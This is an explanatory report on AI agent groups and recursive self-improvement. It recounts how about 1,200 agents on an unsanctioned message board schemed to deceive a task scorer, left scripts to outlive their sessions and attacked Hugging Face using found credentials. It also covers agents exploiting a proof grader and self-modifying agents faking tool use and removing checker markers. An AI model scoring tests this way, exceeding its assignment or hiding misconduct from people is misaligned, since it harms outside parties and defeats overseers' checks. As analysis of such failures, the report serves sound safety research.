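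On 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It left a short request for ideas where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

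METR sorted most of the messages by type. About 37,000 shared information or ideas, 19,000 contained questions or requests, 6,700 reported results and 3,800 were about coordination. Early messages were mostly about solving the tasks, but within two days most messages were about ways to deceive the program that would score the agents' work.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent got its flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks, but hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check they expected. Their errors were correlated because they shared two underlying models and one misleading source, and the board spread the mistake to newcomers.

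### Leaders, rules and volunteers

Ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the bracketed part of the name). PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. PHASEONE[big] then sent out hundreds of assignments, such as investigating the scorer or finding out whether agents could alter their own records. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from PHASEONE[big], sometimes through several intermediaries.

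Nobody had appointed this leader, and its share of assignments fell from nearly 20 percent on the first day to about 5 percent two days later, as other agents took charge of new projects.

The agents also developed rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of a piece of shared work, ask others to wait or veto a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared, and its owner wasn't responding. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace it. It looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar situation and announced a countdown. When no one objected, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

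At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead. Others overwrote shared work or ignored requests to pause. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. Agents shut down after submitting their work, so none could watch the scorer run. An agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a script that would report to the board when scoring began. A fault in the script could ruin the agent's score, and the agent would never see the report. Several agents tried it anyway. After many failures, one of them captured part of the command that started the scorer, with help from about half a dozen others. Agent 49903 deleted its own script minutes before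 submitting because it judged the risk too high.

Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. Many of these agents already expected to fail, so they gave up less than it seemed. One agent that still had a large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Shulman's superorganisms also depend on members that accept such losses. He expected their owners to select for that willingness, but nobody set out to select these agents for it.

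### From the scorer to Hugging Face

The agents hoped to find information about their test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one agent posted working login credentials that it had found on the public internet. Early the next morning, the same agent discovered a weakness in the company's systems. After a second agent confirmed it, hundreds of others abandoned their projects to exploit it. About 700 agents took part in all, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had already been active on the board for some hours.

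The agents split the attack into "lanes", and two of them, JAN183411 and LILY, were among those handing out the work. OpenAI quotes a message in which JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step. It also quotes the reasoning of another agent that decided to wait for permission.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. According to the labels, 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. Another motive was a direct assignment or division of labour for 25 agents, and helping other agents for 21. METR didn't check these labels in detail, and OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions. Interest in the scorer and interest in solutions overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might reveal both the answer and the scoring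 method. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One refused to take part. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, METR found three to six cases where an agent considered telling a human about misconduct, but none did. Some agents treated the board as the authority to consult.

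Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks something outside the agents' control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. By then, the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

### Coordination, copying and common training

Seven hundred agents can do the same thing at once without coordinating, because copies of one model are likely to react similarly to the same obstacle. The July agents also had very similar tasks. They often understood terse, cryptic messages immediately, which METR suggests may be because they were so alike. Two agents apparently independently came up with the idea of a personal mailbox, five hours apart.

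Copying can also look like joint action. Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 mathematical problems. The agents had a message board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs. They had solved 37 problems in about an hour when one agent discovered a fault in the automatic grader. A way to exploit the fault spread through the library and then through messages, and within 27 minutes agents got the other 34 problems marked as solved. To use the exploit, an agent only had to read a file and reuse its contents.

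The DeepMind experiment also shows that agents with the same model and instructions can behave differently. Although the instructions forbade cheating, 9 percent of the agents used the trick without hesitation and 5 percent gave in after some reluctance. Another 24 percent refused to use it and protested, and the remaining 62 percent never noticed it. The protesters filed bug reports and one declared a boycott, but they had no way to remove a false proof or punish the agent that submitted it.

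So much of the July traffic was useful to its readers because the agents had a common goal. One general way to fool the scorer would benefit every agent with an impossible task, so an agent that helped the others often helped itself. The agents on Moltbook had no such common goal.

Coordination requires one agent to change what it does because of what another is doing or has asked for. Similar reactions to similar circumstances are not enough. The July records contain many examples of coordination, including the handover of notes, the countdown before replacing a file and the agents that waited for JAN183411. In another case, an agent considered emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent, with similar training and the same goal, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

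No person organised any of this, but the agents had probably picked up the habit in training. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another through approved tools, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. OpenAI's technical report traces the habit back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. The research model behind most of the July attack was trained while that earlier board existed.

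METR's investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read most of the material because many transcripts run to millions of tokens. METR warns that these agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The same model had also taken part in the attack. The message counts and quoted exchanges are more reliable than the overall impression that the group was efficient.

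The July case remains undecided by the strict standard that Li and colleagues applied to Moltbook. OpenAI says the agents achieved much more by pooling work and computing power than any one of them might have achieved. METR thinks even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have reached some of the board's milestones alone. The scripts that reported on the scorer are the best example, since an agent that has shut down can't learn anything from its own experiment. But METR adds that further experiments are needed to establish how hard the other milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. OpenAI says none of their work improved the score they were trying to raise.

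## How AI systems are used to improve AI systems

In recursive self-improvement, something AI systems produce is used to build the next system. Agents can also work together for months without improving AI, as the bank's twenty agents did when they translated its accounting software.

The process is a loop. A person or an AI agent proposes a change to an AI system, builds the changed version and tests it. If it does better than the old one, they keep it and use it to train or equip the next system, and the next round starts from there. Most real loops involve both people and agents.

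Suppose a coding agent's editing tool can only replace whole files. To correct one line of a long payroll program, the agent has to write out the entire program again, which is slow and can introduce new mistakes. After reading the logs of its failures, the agent proposes and writes a tool that replaces a single passage. Software then runs the new version of the agent on fifty programming tasks. If the new version solves more of them than the old one, it becomes the starting point for the next round.

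The loop is recursive only if the improved agent makes the next changes, so that the better editing tool also helps it write the next improvement. If the old agent kept making all the changes, they would improve the product without improving the agent that makes them. At the extreme, no people would be involved and "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it", in Jack Clark's words, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

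### Three things a round can pass on

Genewein and colleagues describe three routes to recursive improvement and compare them to the ways human intelligence developed. The routes differ in what carries over from one round of improvement to the next.

The "genetic" route passes on code and designs, including the structure of the neural network, the training procedure, the software around a model and the chips it runs on. Designs determine how capable a system could become with ideal data, and how efficiently it turns computing power into ability. Genewein and colleagues think this route could matter much more for AI than genetic change has mattered for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared, because an AI system's code is so easy to edit. A new network structure usually requires training a model with new weights, whereas a new editing tool leaves the weights unchanged.

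The "memetic" route passes on data and tools, such as the stored proofs, programs and notes compared earlier to human culture. A developer can train the next model on them or put them in its context, which leaves its weights unchanged. AlphaZero improved this way through training, learning from better and better games while its design stayed fixed.

In the "cooperative" route, agents pass on a way of dividing the work and the resources this saves. If a specialist in writing tests makes the bank's whole project a fifth cheaper, the bank can run 25 agents for the price of 20. One of the extra five might specialise in something that previously wasn't worth an agent's time, saving more money. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he'd had to farm or hunt for food, however many physics books he had. They are unsure how much this route will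 contribute. The specialists in today's groups are often one general model with different prompts, and much of the gain comes from agents working in parallel.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

The first route has produced the clearest case of AI improving how a large company builds AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that searches for better algorithms. A user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and, normally, an evaluator, which is software that scores proposed solutions. Two Gemini models then write altered versions of the program, a fast one to cover many ideas and a stronger one to explore ideas in more depth. The evaluator scores the results, and the system puts some of the better programs into the prompts for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this to natural selection,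 with the language model supplying the mutations.

One program AlphaEvolve worked on was a kernel, a small, heavily used piece of code that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the multiplication, which made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Gemini models wrote the new version, so they helped speed up Gemini's training.

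Amdahl's law explains why a large speedup in the kernel produced only a small one overall. If the kernel originally took a share f of training time, running it 1.23 times as fast saves f × (1 − 1/1.23), or 0.187f, of that time. If the saving was 1 percent, f was about 5 percent, so even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only about 5 percent.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the new circuit had to pass checks that it still calculated correctly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, calls the system a regular tool for designing the next generation of those chips. The system also found better rules for managing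 a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

AlphaEvolve's discoveries make the next model cheaper or quicker to produce, but AlphaEvolve doesn't change the weights of the Gemini models that run it. The discoveries don't directly make the next model more intelligent, although a developer can spend the savings on a larger one. People choose the problems and decide which results to use. The figures are Google's own, but running time and computing use are easy for a company to measure, and Google had a practical reason to measure them correctly.

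The human work can be substantial, depending on how exact the goal is. Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems with exact goals, such as fitting as many spheres as possible around another sphere, and could set up most of the experiments in a few hours each. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of the problems and improved on it in 20 percent. When the goal isn't yet exact, experts may have to work out what they are asking for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions.

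### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a user gives it, while in other experiments an agent improves its own program. The theoretical model for these experiments is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this for an agent built on a language model, because the same change, such as an extra tool, may help one model and make another perform worse.

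In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They began with one simple coding agent with a command line and a tool that could only view or overwrite whole files. In each round, software chose an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent studied the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a feature and added it to a copy of its code. The copy joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

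After 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, up from the original agent's 20 percent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and had started making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best one.

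Zhang and colleagues used a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the self-modifications, which changed only the code around it, because training new models would have been too expensive. The agents also couldn't edit the procedure that chose parents and managed the archive. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still performed worse than the best commercial systems.

Two comparisons tested whether the recursive part mattered. In the first, the original agent made all the changes. The agents it produced improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off. The second had no archive, so each round had to start from the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, the search could continue through versions that were temporarily worse, and the best SWE-bench agent had two such setbacks in its ancestry. These comparisons suggest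 that better coding agents are also better at improving coding agents, at least over 80 rounds.

The new code also helped with a different model and different tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 percent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with the original's 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models may need less elaborate code around them, at least on existing tests. If so, agents that run on newer models won't need some of the code that earlier agents wrote for themselves.

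Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates each agent by all its descendants, since a mediocre agent can produce excellent ones. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a software fault. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the improvements.

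### Pooling experience across a population

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, separate lines of descent learned nothing from one another. If one agent invented a good debugging tool, only its descendants inherited it. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group-Evolving Agents* that animals have to evolve in roughly this way, but software doesn't. Their method combines self-improvement with the kind of sharing described earlier.

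In each round, software picks two parents. For each agent in the archive it calculates

score = performance × √novelty

Performance is the share of coding tasks the agent solves. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets solved by the four agents most similar to it. An agent with a performance of 0.50 and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20. One with a performance of 0.45 and a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.225, so the method ranks it higher despite its lower performance.

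The two parents then pool their records. Each contributes the changes made to its code so far and a full log of one task it failed, including its answer and the test result. Both parents read the whole pool, and each produces a modified version of itself. The children can therefore adopt ideas from either parent while keeping different code.

Weng and colleagues compared this with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced the same number of agents (60 on SWE-bench).

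| Measure | Separate lines | Pooled experience |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Fifth-best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Best agent, Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Ancestors that contributed to the best SWE-bench agent | 9 | 17 |
| Average rounds needed to repair an inserted fault | 5.0 | 1.4 |

They also traced nine useful tools through the SWE-bench runs. The best agent from the pooled method had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent from the separate lines had five. The other four had all appeared in the same run, but in agents that weren't its ancestors.

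This is direct evidence that sharing can make self-improvement more efficient. The repair result is less impressive than it looks, though, because the faulty agent was paired with a working agent and could see how it operated. A run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000, mostly for testing the agents.

Again, the agents changed only their code. Two-thirds of the way through the SWE-bench runs, the experimenters switched the agents' model from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both methods got the stronger model at the same stage, so the comparison between them is fair, but the rise from 20 to 71 percent over the whole run may be partly due to the switch. Weng and colleagues also compare their agents with hand-built ones, which scored 71.8 percent on SWE-bench and 52 percent on Polyglot. The hand-built agents ran on GPT-5, so differences in score may reflect the model as well as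 the design.

### How much laboratory research AI does

AI companies also measure how well their models do AI research. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast by April 2026.

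In this task, Claude changes another model's training code, not its own weights. The improvement from 3 to 52 came from successive Claude models, which Anthropic's staff built with growing help from Claude. The task therefore measures one skill required for the loop, but doesn't show the loop running by itself.

The possible speed-up also depends on how slow the original code is. Engineers had already spent years tuning Google's training code when AlphaEvolve found its 1 percent improvement. The two results came from different models working on different problems almost a year apart, so they don't establish how good AI is at this work. But the 1 percent improvement is a reason not to treat "52 times" as a forecast for training the largest models.

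In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that AI is already speeding up AI development. The company reports that Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code merged, or accepted, into its shared software, up from the low single digits before it introduced its coding agent in February 2025. BeInCrypto reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

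The amount of code an engineer merges is a poor measure of research, so an eightfold increase doesn't necessarily mean a matching increase in discoveries. By this measure, a thousand lines of routine tests count for more than ten lines that contain a new training method. Agents also make it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

Anthropic reported all these figures itself. It chose the measures, holds the data and has a commercial interest in appearing to be ahead. It also has a reason to be careful, since its own engineers would notice an absurd claim. The figures probably reflect a real change in how those engineers work, but they don't show how much of the research itself Claude does.

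According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, people across the industry still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Anthropic likewise says that its systems can't yet design and develop a successor by themselves, and that it isn't inevitable that they will. People are nonetheless starting companies to pursue that goal. Jeff Dean is leaving Google to launch Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs.

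### A loop improves only what its test measures

Testing limits these loops more than any other step. A loop keeps whatever scores well, so it improves the qualities that affect the score and may damage the others. A coding agent selected only for passing tests could start writing programs that pass them but are insecure or impossible to read. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify such a flaw from one generation to the next.

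Luck can make even a fair test misleading. Suppose a loop produces 80 versions of an agent, each with an even chance of solving any given task. On a test of 60 tasks, they will average 50 percent, but the best of the 80 will score about 66 percent. An experimenter who reports the best score will see a 16-point gain even though the agent has not improved. If that version were tested again on new tasks, it would score about 50 percent.

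Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the most promising agents on 140 more tasks. The results on a different benchmark are stronger evidence, since luck on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to another. A model can also score higher because it saw the tasks in training. Zhang and colleagues note that this is probably true of SWE-bench, because it is so widely used, and less likely for Polyglot.

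A thorough search will also find ways to raise the score without doing the job. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up a command and its result, including a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the software added special markers to its record of every real tool use. Markers in the model's ordinary text showed that it was imitating a tool instead of using one.

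Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds with a new score, which gave an agent a maximum of 2 if it always used real tools and never faked using one. One agent scored 1.67 by reducing its faked tool use. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, because it had removed the code that added the markers the checker relied on, although it had been instructed not to change the markers. The checking code was hidden from the agents in this run, and Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more common when agents could see the code.

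If the experimenters had gone by the score alone, they would have selected the wrong agent. They found the trick because they read the change, which was short. People couldn't read every change in a loop that makes thousands a day, and agents that read them instead might miss the same things. The July attack on Hugging Face and the fault in Google DeepMind's proof checker, described in the previous section, show what groups of agents can do when they target the scorer.

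Genewein and colleagues regard what they call the Evaluation Problem as one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. A self-improvement loop meant to produce general intelligence needs a test that covers general ability, gives frequent and precise feedback, and still works after the systems surpass people. Existing benchmarks already stop being useful quickly as models reach the top scores. If developers can't produce better tests as fast as the systems improve, the loop may stall or start improving the wrong thing.

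### Training on a model's own output

The second route, through data, has a similar problem. Developers are running short of new human writing to train on, and models can produce any amount of text. But Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that if each model simply trains on the previous one's output, performance levels off and can get worse.

When each new model is trained only on the previous one's output, uncommon knowledge drops out over many generations. As a simplified example, suppose a model uses a certain rare legal term in one of every 1,000 answers, and a developer trains a new model only on 1,000 of its answers. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) that none of them contains the term. If none does, the new model never learns it, and neither will any model trained on that model's output. Mistakes in one generation also become part of the next one's training data.

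Developers can improve a model by training it on its best work instead of its typical work. If a model solves a difficult problem in 1 percent of its attempts, the developer can run 500 attempts and keep only the correct solutions, about five. A model trained on many such solutions learns from answers its predecessor rarely produced. If the new model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts, it needs only a tenth as many to produce the same number of solutions, which frees computing power for harder problems.

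AlphaZero used the same principle when it trained on the moves its search selected. Genewein and colleagues think a similar process could provide much of the data for future language models, particularly if companies use more computing power to improve the answers they give to millions of users. They cite several successful methods of curating generated data, so the shortage of human text may slow progress without stopping it.

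This works only if there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones, as with picking the best result from many teams of agents. Models may therefore improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the work. Those improvements would help more with the coding in AI research than with choosing worthwhile questions or interpreting results.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to build tests for systems that surpass human experts. The first is to automate the tests, for example by having some systems set problems for others or by making systems compete directly. It is hard to ensure that a finite set of such contests measures general ability, since a system could become superb at the contests and nothing else. The second is to judge systems by progress on an open-ended goal, such as science as a whole, which nobody could achieve with a narrow trick. But scientific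 success comes rarely and can take years to confirm, so a loop that depended on it would have long waits between rounds.

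## Whether improvement would speed itself up

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. But AI systems can keep improving their successors without the pace speeding up, if each gain is harder to find than the last. Economists studied this problem in ordinary research long before anyone could automate it, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

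### A model with two exponents

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research work it can do on a fixed set of chips. If engineers find a way to run the same model with half the computing power, A doubles, because the chips can now run twice as many copies. Jones's equation relates the speed at which A rises to the amount of research labour, L, with a constant δ to set the units:

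speed of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ is the parallel penalty. It is normally below 1, because people working on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate the rest. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), and a hundred times as many researchers make it about 16 times as fast.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

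growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, the growth rate that a given team can achieve falls by 29 percent each time A doubles. AI research has already used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which researchers can discover only once.

With a constant number of human researchers, growth in this model slows down for good. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what changes when AI does all the research. On fixed hardware, L is proportional to A, since better software means more artificial researchers. Substituting A for L gives

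growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

where k is a constant that depends on the amount of hardware. Each doubling of A now has two effects. It doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it leaves harder ideas to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β.

Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or 1.07, with every doubling, so each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last. If λ is 0.4, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last.

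| Total improvement in A | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| About a billionfold (30 doublings) | 6.5 years | 15 years | 49 years |
| Unlimited | 7.5 years | never | never |

With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. The total is 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 times the length of the first doubling, so in theory A becomes infinite after seven and a half years. With λ at 0.4, progress slows from the start, but the software still becomes a thousand times better in seven years. The world could therefore change very quickly even without an intelligence explosion.

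### Why nothing becomes infinite

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simpler version of the first case in 1985. He imagined AI systems taking over the job of making computers faster. If they took two years to double the speed, they would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen.

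The equation wrongly assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Somebody first has to design, train, test and deploy the next system. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. Training runs alone can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In the first column of the table, the doubling time falls to three months after ten doublings. From then on, a laboratory with three-month training runs would have to shorten them or get more than one doubling out of each.

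If each round takes some minimum time, larger gains per round can't make A infinite by any finite date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that A can reach infinity at a finite date only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he considers highly unlikely. Growth could still be faster than exponential even if every round took three months. A might double in one round, quadruple in the next and rise sixteenfold in the one after that. Ord thinks this kind of growth has received too little attention, because the usual equation has no case between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

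A itself also has a ceiling. A chip can do only so many operations a second, so software that already uses half of them can become at most twice as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives this example but adds that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to make growth level off in an S-curve, as they usually do in nature.

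The height of the ceiling matters more than the date at which the equation breaks down. If λ is 0.6, a ceiling at a billionfold improvement would end the process only a year before the supposed infinity. A ceiling at tenfold would end it within about a year and a half of the start, and few people would call a tenfold improvement an explosion.

### What connecting the copies could do to λ

Networking affects acceleration mainly through the parallel penalty. Suppose a field has 10,000 equally promising ideas and each agent tries one at random. Five thousand agents will try about 3,900 different ideas, and 10,000 agents will try about 6,300. Doubling the number of agents raises the number of ideas tried by 61 percent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.68.

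If the agents instead keep a shared list and cross off each idea as one of them takes it, 10,000 agents try exactly twice as many ideas as 5,000, and λ is 1. But if the agents have no list and are copies that think so alike that they all choose from the same 1,000 ideas, the first 5,000 agents cover 993 of them. Another 5,000 add almost nothing, and λ is close to zero. With β at 0.5, improvement would accelerate in the first two groups and stall in the third.

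Real copies would probably fall between these cases. A shared list is easy to keep, and agents can also report failures, which human scientists often don't publish. But agents that read the same reports may adopt the same mistaken assumptions, as the agents on the July message board did about the scorer. Leading models' errors are correlated, which suggests that mixing models from different companies would only partly solve the problem.

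Besides removing duplication, sharing could in principle make each researcher more productive as the population grows, because everyone picks up useful results from everyone else. Ord considers a case in which each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the population. Total research effort then grows faster than the number of researchers, and A grows faster than exponentially, though it never becomes infinite. Ord warns that even a little duplication, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily cancel this effect.

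The published estimates don't show which of these effects is stronger. Tadepalli explains that historical data can't separate λ from other parameters such as β, and that the data come from periods when people did nearly all the research. Experiments with teams of agents measure how well a team does a task, not how fast AI improves as the number of artificial researchers grows. Naam argues that extra agents bring rapidly shrinking gains on hard problems. If that also holds for AI research, it would suggest a low λ. As an easy first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and no extra computing power.

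### Estimates from past research

Although λ and β are hard to separate, their ratio is enough to tell whether this simple model accelerates. If the research labour has been growing at a steady rate and A has too, the equation for the growth rate implies

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of research labour

This ratio, usually called r, is the return to research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the two worked cases, r is 1.2 and 0.8. If the number of researchers in a field triples every year and software efficiency does too, r is 1.

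Eth and Davidson set out this approach in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Erdil and others have made similar estimates. Tadepalli collects them and adds a new one:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
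| Erdil and others | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running costs of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, use Ho and Whitfill's central values. They calculate that the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half if AI took over all the research, r stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared. They call the evidence preliminary and say it relies on limited data and stylised models.

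A more serious doubt is that the model holds hardware fixed, whereas the historical gains came while companies were using more and more of it. Gundlach and others rebuilt old designs with and without particular innovations to see which ones had mattered. Of a roughly 6,900-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining 2.6-fold gain, about 9 percent a year, came from changes that would have helped equally at any scale. Dividing that annual rate by Tadepalli's figure for growth in research staff would give an r of about 0.1.

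Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less discouraging explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large systems because they expected to have larger systems. If the hardware stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods and find them. The historical record can't show how many such methods exist.

Tadepalli also questions whether a single number can represent all AI research. In the simple model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Progress can make AI cheaper to use for tasks it can already do (efficiency) or let it take on new ones (capability).

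Acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing for its own tasks, but the tasks that still require humans limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to METR's figures, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. If research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1, and 1.07 for efficiency.

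Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges that the evidence allows, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are rough and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove nearly half the uncertainty about the outcome, but existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

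### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. Adding a million agents without adding chips might therefore produce many ideas that nobody can test.

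How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Gas and electric heating are good substitutes, since a household can heat its rooms with either. Taxis and taxi drivers are poor ones, because a second driver is of little use without a second car. The standard formula for combining labour L and experimental computing E, with equal weights, is

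research output = (½ × E^s + ½ × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose labour and computing both start at 1, and labour then rises a hundredfold while computing stays the same. If σ is 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how much labour is added. At 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and even infinite labour could only double it. At 0, it doesn't rise at all.

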